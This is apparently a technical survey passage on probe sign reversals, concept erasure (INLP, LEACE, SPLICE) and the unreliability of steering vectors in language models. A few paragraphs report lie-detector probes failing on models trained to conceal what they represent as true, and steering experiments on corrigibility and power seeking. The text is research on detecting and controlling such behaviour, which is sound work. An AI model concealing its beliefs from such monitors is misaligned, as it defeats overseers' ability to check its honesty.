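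*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a below-chance score cannot show that truth was lost. If the training examples all come from a model following instructions to answer correctly, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, and a probe may learn either. When the instructions prescribe false answers, the two labels become opposites. A probe that identifies the prescribed answer 95 per cent of the time will then identify the true one 5 per cent of the time, whatever else the activations contain. The paper compares the prescribed answer to Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction and recommends training on both compliant and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist. Lampinen and colleagues used opposite-day examples on much the same principle, but their probes still reversed in longer conversations.

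### Telling a reversed signal from no signal

On a balanced test, 50 per cent accuracy is no evidence that the probe's output is related to truth, but 10 per cent is strong evidence, because reversing every answer would give 90 per cent. The gap below chance must be larger than sampling error would explain. With 100 independent statements, random guessing has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so 45 per cent is weak evidence, while 30 per cent is four standard deviations below chance. Statements built from one template are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

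*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports both near-chance performance and a sign reversal for one truth probe. The probe scored 0.628 on replies from personas that contradict facts, which the paper describes as close to chance, and 0.070 on a test of compliance. Moving the probe to the token that ends the model's turn raised the persona score to 0.900 but the compliance score only to 0.164, so the sign on the compliance test was still reversed.

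A probe can also rank true statements above false ones even when its accuracy is at chance. If every score rises by the same amount, a fixed threshold may call every statement true and score 50 per cent on balanced data, but the ranking stays the same. Such a shift does not change AUROC or Lampinen and colleagues' margin. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that a chat template changed the offset of its truth probe but not the direction, so it reported differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

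Opposite signals can also cancel in an average. In the worked example, the affirmative direction classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one wrongly, so its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. Scoring each kind of statement separately reveals the reversal.

| Accuracy on balanced data | AUROC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50 per cent | Near 0.5 overall and in each subgroup | No detectable signal along the direction |
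| Near 50 per cent | Well above 0.5 | Right direction, wrong threshold |
| Near 50 per cent | Well above 0.5 in some subgroups and well below it in others | Sign depends on the subgroup |
| Well below 50 per cent | Well below 0.5 | Reversed signal |

Selecting the best result raises the score expected by chance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) chose the best layer of a small Qwen model and obtained an AUROC of 0.938. When it repeated the procedure in a permutation test, the AUROC averaged 0.588, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. Choosing the better of two signs on the test data also raises the score expected by chance, and it makes a score below 0.5 impossible.

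Reversing a probe that scores below chance helps only on data where the truth direction is reversed. If a probe trained on affirmative statements were reversed, it would improve on negated statements but fail on affirmative ones. Training on both kinds of context removes the need to know in advance which sign applies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, adding training questions that the model had to answer with the opposite of the truth produced the most robust probe.

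Activation probes remain unreliable on models trained to conceal what they represent as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 such models, and every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82 per cent balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

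## Removing gender from word vectors and choosing how many directions to project out

The experiments on truth suggest that one direction is sometimes too few. Researchers had faced the same question of how many directions to use several years earlier, when they tried to remove gender from word embeddings. A word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model's activations for a word change with the context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Simple arithmetic on its vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The researchers proposed finding the direction that represents gender and projecting it out.

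### A gender direction from ten word pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from ten word pairs, including she and he, woman and man, and Mary and John. They combined several pairs because a single pair can be misleading ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). For each pair, they subtracted the midpoint of the two word vectors from both, then ran PCA on the results. The leading components span what they call the gender subspace.

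One passage of the paper describes PCA on the differences between paired words. This could have caused the same fault as in repeng, where centring removed the concept. A comment in the source code of Responsibly, a toolkit for measuring bias in embeddings, calls this passage a mistake. The toolkit follows the original program, which centres within each pair and so keeps the average difference.

Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the first component explained most of the variance. Ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so each component would explain only about a tenth of the variance. *Visualizing the Debiasing of a Word Embedding*, a student replication from Carleton College, found that the first two components together explained about 70 per cent.

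Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, report a lower figure of about 48 per cent for the first component and nearly 80 per cent for the first five together. They describe their pair differences as centred across pairs. If this means they subtracted the average difference, the 48 per cent would not measure how much of gender lies along one direction.

To neutralise a word vector w, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract (w·g)g, where g is the first principal component, and rescale the result to length one. Replacing g with −g doesn't change the result, as with any ablation, but it reverses the sign of the score w·g. When they scored occupations along the difference between "she" and "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end and maestro, skipper and protégé at the male end. If an analyst instead used a principal component that came out reversed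 and kept the same labels for the two ends, maestro would be listed as the most female occupation.

Their summary measure, direct bias, would not reveal the error because it averages the absolute values of the scores. For their 327 occupations, it is 0.08 with either sign.

The Responsibly library uses a chosen pair of words to set the component's sign, because "we cannot control what the PCA will return". It flips the component if the difference between the two words points the wrong way. Using two words is safer than using one. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both scored toward the female end, with "female" further along, so an analyst who chose the sign that gave "male" a male score would have reversed the axis.

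### What one direction leaves behind

In Responsibly's worked example, neutralising the words reduces direct bias from 0.073 to about two billionths. The score had to fall because direct bias measures the same component that neutralising removes.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) labelled words as male or female by their original projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then tested whether they could still recover those labels from the neutralised vectors.

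| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others, accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a word's original score and the gender of its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 |

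Deleting one coordinate out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

Kresin and colleagues removed principal components one after another from three embeddings. Direct bias fell to nearly zero after the first. Scores on the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close sets of words such as male and female names are to other sets such as career and family words, rose and fell unevenly as they removed more. Each removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words tended to lose more of their original neighbours. Removing the later components therefore discarded other information without reliably reducing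 the remaining associations.

### Learning which directions to remove

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked word pairs with a search for any direction that predicts the label. For a label with two values, their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, and rescale its weights to a unit vector w.
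2. Replace every vector x with x − w(w·x), so that this classifier can no longer use it.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and remove its direction in the same way.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so each round deletes one more dimension.

A linear classifier initially separated the vectors of male-leaning and female-leaning words perfectly. Projecting out ten directions lowered its accuracy to 54.4 per cent, and projecting out 35 lowered it to 49.3 per cent. The last 25 directions therefore lowered accuracy by only about five points, although each removed one dimension of the space, as each of the first ten did. Projecting out ten difference vectors from hand-picked word pairs instead left accuracy at 80.7 per cent, so the choice of directions mattered as well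 as the number.

The damage to other information varied. After 35 rounds, the word vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. But when Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession roughly halved, from 0.184 to 0.095.

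Removal reduces accuracy more when the unwanted label is correlated with the useful one. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of tweets, then removed information about the writer's race, which was inferred from dialect. When both groups were equally common in each sentiment class, accuracy fell from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets came from one group and 80 per cent of the sad tweets from the other, it fell from 84 to 67 per cent. The classifier had probably gained some of the lost accuracy by using dialect as a clue to sentiment, but the projection also left it less accurate than on the balanced data.

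### The condition for preventing linear recovery

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that a projection prevents every linear classifier from beating a constant guess, under any of the usual convex measures of error, if and only if it leaves every class with the same average vector.

With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average vector. If all the class averages are equal, the classifier gives them all the same output, so it can do no better than a constant prediction. Conversely, if two averages differ, a small weight along their difference lowers the loss.

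This condition limits the rank. An eraser must delete the differences between each class average and the overall average. Weighted by class size, those differences sum to zero, so k classes give at most k − 1 independent directions. A binary label such as gender needs only one, the difference in means. For 18 parts of speech, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some part-of-speech information recoverable.

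Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. The number of rounds that iterative nullspace projection (INLP) needs is a poor measure of this. Each round projects out the direction of a classifier's weights, which can differ from the direction of the difference in means. When it does, the means still differ after the projection, and INLP needs another round. Some safety behaviours in chat models also appear to span several directions.

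In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared projecting the difference in means out of word vectors once with running 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as INLP did, and it changed words' neighbours less. INLP did better on the association test, but most of its additional effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so the researchers doubt that it was removing subtler forms of bias.

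The condition also explains why removing the direction from Bolukbasi and colleagues left so much gender information in the word vectors. They estimated that direction from words such as "she" and "he", but Gonen and Goldberg recovered the labels of words such as "nurse" and "captain". Removing the direction makes the average vector for words like "nurse" equal to the average for words like "captain" only if the difference between those averages lies along it.

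### Orthogonal and oblique removal in two dimensions

Equal averages determine what an eraser must delete but not where it must put the remaining points. Let δ be the difference in means, μ the overall average and S the covariance of all the vectors. Orthogonal removal is ordinary ablation along δ. For a binary label, the method of Belrose and colleagues, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), reduces to

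r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀS⁻¹δ].

LEACE also subtracts a multiple of δ, but it uses S⁻¹δ, which is proportional to the weights of a linear discriminant, to set the multiple. The projection is therefore oblique, meaning it need not move points perpendicular to the surface they land on. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear map with a constant shift can equalise the averages with a smaller mean squared change.

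An example from their appendix has four equally likely points. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) are positive, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) are negative. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2). The covariance matrix S has variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, so S⁻¹δ is proportional to (−1, 1). The table adds one round of INLP for comparison.

| Original point | Class | One round of INLP | Orthogonal removal of δ | LEACE |
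|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Positive | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | Negative | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | Positive | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | Negative | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Orthogonal removal and LEACE both leave one positive and one negative point at each remaining location, so no classifier can separate the classes. Orthogonal removal sets the second coordinate to zero, while LEACE replaces it with the first coordinate, the best linear estimate of its value that contains no information about the class. LEACE's mean squared change is therefore half that of orthogonal removal.

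The best separating direction is (−1, 1), because the second coordinate minus the first is 1 for every positive point and −1 for every negative one. After INLP removes that direction, the two classes still have different averages, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and a threshold can still classify three of the four points correctly. A second round would move every point to (0, 0), for a mean squared change of 3, and remove the information that both other methods keep.

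Oblique projection can lengthen a vector. In the example, LEACE moves (1, 0) to (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE throughout a language model, the activations at some layers grew until the calculation failed. They fixed this by mixing the oblique projection with the orthogonal one. Both delete δ, so any mixture of them does too.

### Erasure inside language models

Belrose and colleagues could apply LEACE at every layer because it removes so few dimensions, whereas INLP did too much damage for this to be practical. They fitted LEACE to each layer in order, using activations computed after erasing the concept at all earlier layers. The table gives the error in predicting text, in bits per byte, after they removed part of speech. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) uses an orthogonal projection to remove the same directions as LEACE at a given layer.

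| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone, without a model | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

An analyst who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. LEACE may overestimate it too, at least in Pythia. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still predict text at least as well as predictions based only on token frequencies, but Pythia did worse after LEACE.

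Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on the results without regularisation makes the same predictions with either. In the example above, the oblique and orthogonal projections both keep exactly the first coordinate. The choice between them can matter when the later weights stay fixed, as they usually do when researchers edit a language model's activations.

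SPLICE (later SPLINCE) deletes the same directions as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label that the analyst wants to keep. One experiment used it to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no effect.

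| Projection | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods had similar effects on stereotypes, but they differed widely on factual gender. SPLICE kept the most of it, although in Llama 2 it raised the effect of factual gender well above its original value. These projections were at the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

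Averages can also be equal across a whole dataset but differ within groups. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the unwanted label is associated with a useful one, an eraser that equalises the averages both overall and within each group must remove all linear signal for the useful label.

Suppose 90 per cent of the women in a dataset and 10 per cent of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a doctor. Suppose also that men and women have the same average vector within each profession, m₁ for nurses and m₀ for doctors. The women's overall average is then 0.9m₁ + 0.1m₀ and the men's is 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀. The difference is 0.8(m₁ − m₀), which is zero only if nurses and doctors have the same average.

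He and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to equalise the averages within each group and leave the remaining overall difference in place. They tested it on image models, and on chest X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. The proof applies to vectors from any model. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2020, and in their experiments on biographies they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

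He and colleagues also warn against the common check of running a linear probe on the data used to fit the LEACE eraser. A fully fitted probe must score at chance on that data, so the result doesn't show whether the erasure works on new data.

None of these linear methods guarantees that a non-linear classifier can't recover the concept, and *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can guarantee this without damaging other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called this "largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a newer approach on BERT and GPT-2. An encoder produces a representation intended to omit the concept, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that representation and a stated value of the concept. To steer, the user gives the decoder a different value, so they don't have to choose the sign of a direction.

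The evaluation trains new classifiers on the erased representations to see what they can recover, but the result can depend heavily on the classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, one non-linear classifier scored at chance, while a small neural network still identified gender with 85 per cent accuracy.

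## Steering vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

The most common kind of steering vector is the average difference between many positive and negative activations. Such a vector can steer in the intended direction on average across a dataset while steering many of the individual inputs in the opposite direction. Tests that report only the overall effect don't show this. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was the first paper to measure the effect on each input separately.

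### Measuring the effect on each input

Each question in the experiment had two possible answers, a positive one that showed a behaviour and a negative one that did not. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for the negative answer from its logit for the positive one. They did this at seven steering multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the input's steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector shifts the model towards the negative answer, the opposite of the intended effect.

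Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, on subjects from corrigibility to interest in music, and two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. Every vector was a difference in means, so the labels fixed its sign. Slopes still varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had negative slopes. A badly chosen layer doesn't explain this, because repeating the layer search for the worst datasets nearly always gave the same layer.

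The answer labels are part of the explanation. The researchers made "A" the positive answer for half the training questions and "B" for the other half, and they balanced "Yes" and "No" in the same way. Many vectors still worked better when the positive answer had a particular label. The favoured letter was "B" for one corrigibility dataset and "A" for a dataset on self-awareness. In the extreme case, a vector that only favoured "A" would push the model towards the positive answer on half of a balanced test set and away from it on the other half. The labels accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

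The datasets ranked similarly by average slope in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The problem therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and the questions than on the model. Tan and colleagues suggested that some behaviours that were hard to steer might correspond to several separate behaviours inside the model.

### Directional agreement

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations used to build each vector. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes these experiments more fully. The experiments used the same Llama model and 36 datasets, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it.

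An input counted as reversed if adding the steering vector with a multiplier of 1 lowered its logit difference. A reversed input does not always have a negative slope, because the slope is zero when the logit difference falls by the same amount whether the vector is added or subtracted. About a third of all inputs were reversed, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

To compute directional agreement, let dᵢ be the positive activation minus the negative one for pair i, and let s be the average of all N differences, which is the steering vector. The agreement is the average cosine between each difference and s:

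agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(dᵢ, s).

Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer inputs that steering pushed the wrong way, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. Steering pushed between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of inputs the wrong way in the six most steerable datasets, depending on how the researchers wrote the training prompts, and about half in the six least steerable.

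Disagreement also shortens the steering vector s, because opposing differences cancel in the average. If every difference has the same length L, the agreement is exactly ‖s‖/L. In Braun's thesis, individual differences were about twice as long as s in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Lengths varied fairly little within a dataset, so these ratios imply agreements of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about 60 degrees from the steering vector. For comparison, 250 mutually perpendicular differences of equal length would have an agreement of 0.06.

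A second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separated along s. In the least steerable datasets, they overlapped heavily along s but separated completely along directions from linear discriminant analysis. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction existed, because the test used only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of the points it was fitted to.

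Rewriting the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no format was consistently better than the others. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others, but this was much less true of individual inputs. For some pairs of formats, the inputs that responded best to one vector tended to respond worst to the other, so whether an input is pushed the wrong way depends on the vector as well as the input itself.

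These results are correlations from one model and one kind of test. High agreement may not itself cause steering to work, as the thesis acknowledges. Both could result from the model representing a behaviour consistently.

### The right sign for seven inputs and the wrong one for three

Suppose seven pairs have the difference (3, 1) and three have (−3, 1). The average is s = (1.2, 1). Its cosine is 0.93 with each of the seven and −0.53 with each of the three, so the directional agreement is 0.49.

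Suppose also that an input's response to a steering vector is the dot product of that vector with the input's own difference. The vectors in the table all have length 1.56, the same as s.

| Steering vector | Effect on each of the seven | Effect on each of the three | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average difference, s | 4.6 | −2.6 | 2.4 |
| Its negative, −s | −4.6 | 2.6 | −2.4 |
| The shared direction, (0, 1.56) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
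| Each group's own difference, rescaled | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Reversing s helps the three inputs but harms the other seven. The shared direction helps all ten, but its average effect is smaller. Under the assumption about responses, the average effect of any vector v is s·v, which for a given length is largest when v points along s. The difference in means therefore has the largest average effect of any single vector of the same length, but in this case it pushes three inputs the wrong way. The two groups share one component and have opposite signs on the other, much like truth directions that reverse on negated statements.

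The same agreement can arise without any reversals. If all ten differences had a cosine of 0.49 with their average, because each also contained an unrelated perpendicular component, the agreement would still be 0.49 but every effect would be positive. Analysts should therefore plot the individual cosines as well as average them. A separate cluster of negative values suggests that the vector combines at least two different directions.

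### Different vectors for different regions

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such clusters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They grouped the negative activations from a corrigibility dataset and computed a separate steering vector for each group. These vectors lay far from the overall vector and formed clusters of their own.

Some of this spread could come from the grouping itself. Suppose one coordinate is noise, equal to 1 or −1 independently in each activation. Grouping the negative activations by that coordinate gives groups that average 1 and −1 on it, while their positive partners average 0 in both groups. The two group vectors then differ by 2 along that coordinate, even though every pair has the same true shift. Running the procedure on simulated data with a single true shift would show how much spread the grouping alone produces.

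Raval and colleagues' method steers activations without using the groups directly. It maps each activation into a curved space with a polynomial version of PCA, moves it in the direction from the negative average to the positive one, and maps it back. The same step in the curved space can displace two activations differently. On the corrigibility data, the distribution of cosines between these displacements and the overall direction had several peaks. The fitted map produces the displacements, so the peaks describe how the method acts and are not independent evidence about the model.

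The table compares this method with steering along the difference in means, in the Llama model and a small Phi model. The first four rows give the increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The other rows give the increase in a trait score out of 100, which another model assigned.

| Target | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
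| Power seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 5. One of those 5 was corrigibility in the Llama model, the case Raval and colleagues used to illustrate clustered directions. Evidence of clusters is therefore not enough to predict that local steering will help.

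They propose checking, more specifically, whether the method moves an activation further when its positive partner is further away. The rank correlation between the two distances was 0.38 to 0.54 for the other three behaviours, where Curveball helped, and −0.42 for corrigibility. It was 0 to 0.14 for the four traits, where the results were mixed. The check fits these cases, but there are only eight.

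### Matching clusters by optimal transport

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses the clusters in its steering rule. The method starts from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. If the negative and positive activations form two bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, the optimal transport shifts every point by the difference in means, so a single steering vector is ideal.

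Their method, CHaRS, allows for several clouds on each side:

1. Group the negative activations into K clusters with centres aᵢ, and the positive ones into K clusters with centres bⱼ.
2. Find a matching Pᵢⱼ that says how much of negative cluster i should move to positive cluster j, at the lowest total squared distance. A small smoothing term lets a cluster split its weight among several partners.
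3. Compute a local vector vᵢⱼ = bⱼ − aᵢ for each possible match.
4. For a new activation x, add a weighted average of the local vectors. The weight on vᵢⱼ is proportional to Pᵢⱼ and decreases with the distance from x to aᵢ.

If the negative activations of the seven pairs in the earlier example are at (0, 0) and those of the other three are at (0, 10), their positive partners are at (3, 1) and (−3, 11). The matching with the smallest total distance pairs the clusters correctly, because each is much closer to its own partner than to the other. We weight a cluster at distance r in proportion to exp(−r²/50).

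| Activation | Vector that CHaRS adds |
|---|---|
| (0, 0), where the seven are | (2.67, 1) |
| (0, 5), halfway | (1.2, 1) |
| (0, 10), where the three are | (−1.56, 1) |

Halfway between the clusters, the method adds the ordinary difference in means. At (0, 10) the first coordinate has changed sign, so the three inputs are no longer reversed.

This works only because the two groups start in different places. If all ten negative activations were at (0, 0), no rule based on the activation could separate the inputs that needed (3, 1) from those that needed (−3, 1). The matching also assumes that each cluster's nearest counterpart is the right one, which may be false if a behaviour moves activations a long way.

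With K clusters on each side, the local vectors vary around their average in at most 2K − 2 dimensions. This limit comes from counting averages, as does the limit on rank in concept removal. A variant of CHaRS runs PCA on this variation and keeps only the leading components. Their arbitrary signs don't affect the result, because each component is multiplied by a coefficient whose sign flips with it. The analyst still has to choose how many components to keep. Abdullaev and colleagues report that both versions of CHaRS reduced toxic text more than earlier methods, without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

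### Splitting a vector into concepts

A steering vector can also combine several concepts, even when it pushes no input the wrong way. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each vector it receives as a combination of a few vectors from a learned list.

For their medical experiment, they used biomedical questions and answers from the PubMedQA dataset as positive examples and general instructions as negative ones. They paired each positive activation with the most similar negative activation in the same batch and trained the autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had 16 vectors and used about four for each difference.

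Two design choices avoid problems that affect PCA. The autoencoder can only add its vectors with positive weights, so each vector has a definite sign and can't be swapped for its negative. The researchers also left the differences uncentred, which kept the average difference that repeng's centring removed.

The researchers then steered a model with each vector and asked another language model to describe how the first model's answers changed. A panel of model judges discarded vectors that were irrelevant, did not match their descriptions or duplicated others. Two to four vectors remained in each of four settings. The table lists them beside the vectors the researchers got by replacing the autoencoder with an SVD.

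| Model and layer | Autoencoder | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 13 | Cell signalling; risk factors and outcomes; anatomy and pathology jargon; medical conditions | Biomedical research; serious medical conditions; environmental damage; cell signalling |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 | Cell signalling; treatments and procedures; research studies; diseases and complications | Health conditions; cell signalling; research and bioengineering |
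| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Cell signalling; disease | Cell signalling; disease; climate change; neural networks; mental health |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | Treatment; research studies; the word "patients"; immunology | Disease prevention and treatment |

Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether each vector had a consistent effect by steering answers to 128 general instructions. A judge named the main concept that steering had added to each answer, and the researchers measured how similar the names were. The difference in means scored between 0.14 and 0.21 across the four settings, while the autoencoder vectors that survived filtering averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. Every surviving vector scored higher than the difference in means from the same setting. Some of this advantage comes from the filtering, which also made randomly chosen differences more consistent, but in most settings the autoencoder's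 vectors still scored higher than the filtered random differences.

### What the variation means for a natural basis

Hiramatsu and colleagues found similar families of concepts across random seeds, but the number of vectors and how finely they divided the concepts varied. The table shows the same pattern across layers and methods. Cell signalling appears in the same three settings with both the autoencoder and the SVD, which is good evidence that it is part of the medical vector there. But the autoencoder kept four, four, two and four vectors, while the SVD kept four, three, five and one.

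It is much safer to claim that the medical vector contains a cell-signalling component than that it consists of four concepts, because the count depends on the length of the list, the number of vectors allowed per difference and what the judges count as a duplicate. Hiramatsu and colleagues use the word "basis" loosely and do not claim that their vectors are independent or perpendicular.

Fixing the signs does not make the decomposition unique. The differences (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be written as positive combinations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they can also be used as the vectors themselves. A preference for using few vectors per difference favours the second description, since each difference then needs only one. If only one vector were allowed in total, the best choice would be near (1, 1), and the concept would appear to have one direction instead of two.

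### When several vectors help, and when the sign is simply wrong

Splitting a steering vector into concepts is useful when the same part of the mixture works for every input. If different inputs require different directions, local vectors are useful, provided the right direction can be predicted from the unsteered activation. Neither approach is likely to help much when the activation differences point in different directions without forming clusters.

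Local vectors also need more data. Braun's thesis found that for most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from all 500. Dividing 250 pairs into five equal clusters leaves 50 for each vector. The least steerable datasets, which have the most to gain from splitting, also needed the most pairs to give a stable vector. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per target. Their method also maps every generated token's activation into the curved space and back. CHaRS needs less computation, but it still compares each activation with every cluster centre, whereas ordinary steering adds one stored vector.

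An analyst should first check that the overall sign is right. When s is a difference in means, the analyst cannot detect a wrong sign from the training activations, because the average dot product of the differences with s is always ‖s‖², which is positive even if adding s suppresses the behaviour. The analyst has to check the model's answers to individual questions, both with s added and with s subtracted.

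| Effect of adding the vector | Effect of subtracting it | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong way for most inputs | Right way for most inputs | Sign wrong overall | Reverse the vector |
| Right way for most, wrong way for an identifiable group | The opposite for both | Disagreement within the data | Try local vectors or a shared direction |
| Right or wrong according to the answer's label | The opposite | Vector favours a letter or word | Ask each question with the labels swapped and average |
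| Wrong way for most inputs | Wrong way for most inputs | Steering disrupts the model | Use a smaller multiplier or another layer |
| Small and mixed | Small and mixed | No usable common direction | Find better examples or another method |

A large share of inputs can be reversed even if they don't form a separate group. If the effects follow a bell curve centred 0.44 standard deviations above zero, a third of them will be negative. Tan and colleagues found distributions with one peak and with two. A single peak was more typical of datasets that steered well, while two peaks were more common in those that steered badly.

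Sorting inputs by their measured effects will always produce a group that appears reversed. The groups should instead be based on something known before steering, such as the topic, the answer label or the cluster that the unsteered activation belongs to, and the difference in effect between them should hold on new questions.

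## Orienting axes found without a target concept

The methods described so far start with a concept, such as honesty or corrigibility, and look for its direction. Researchers can also start with activations that vary in many ways, use PCA to find the axes of greatest variation, and then interpret each axis. They have no positive and negative classes to determine the sign, so they need other information to name and orient each axis.

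### The main axis among 275 characters

Developers train chat models to play a helpful character, often called the Assistant, but the models can play many others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped these characters in three models. They used a language model to generate 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with five prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role.

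Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of the full and partial responses separately and kept each average based on at least ten responses. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They subtracted the mean role vector and ran PCA, then repeated the procedure with 240 character traits. The table gives examples from the two ends of the first component.

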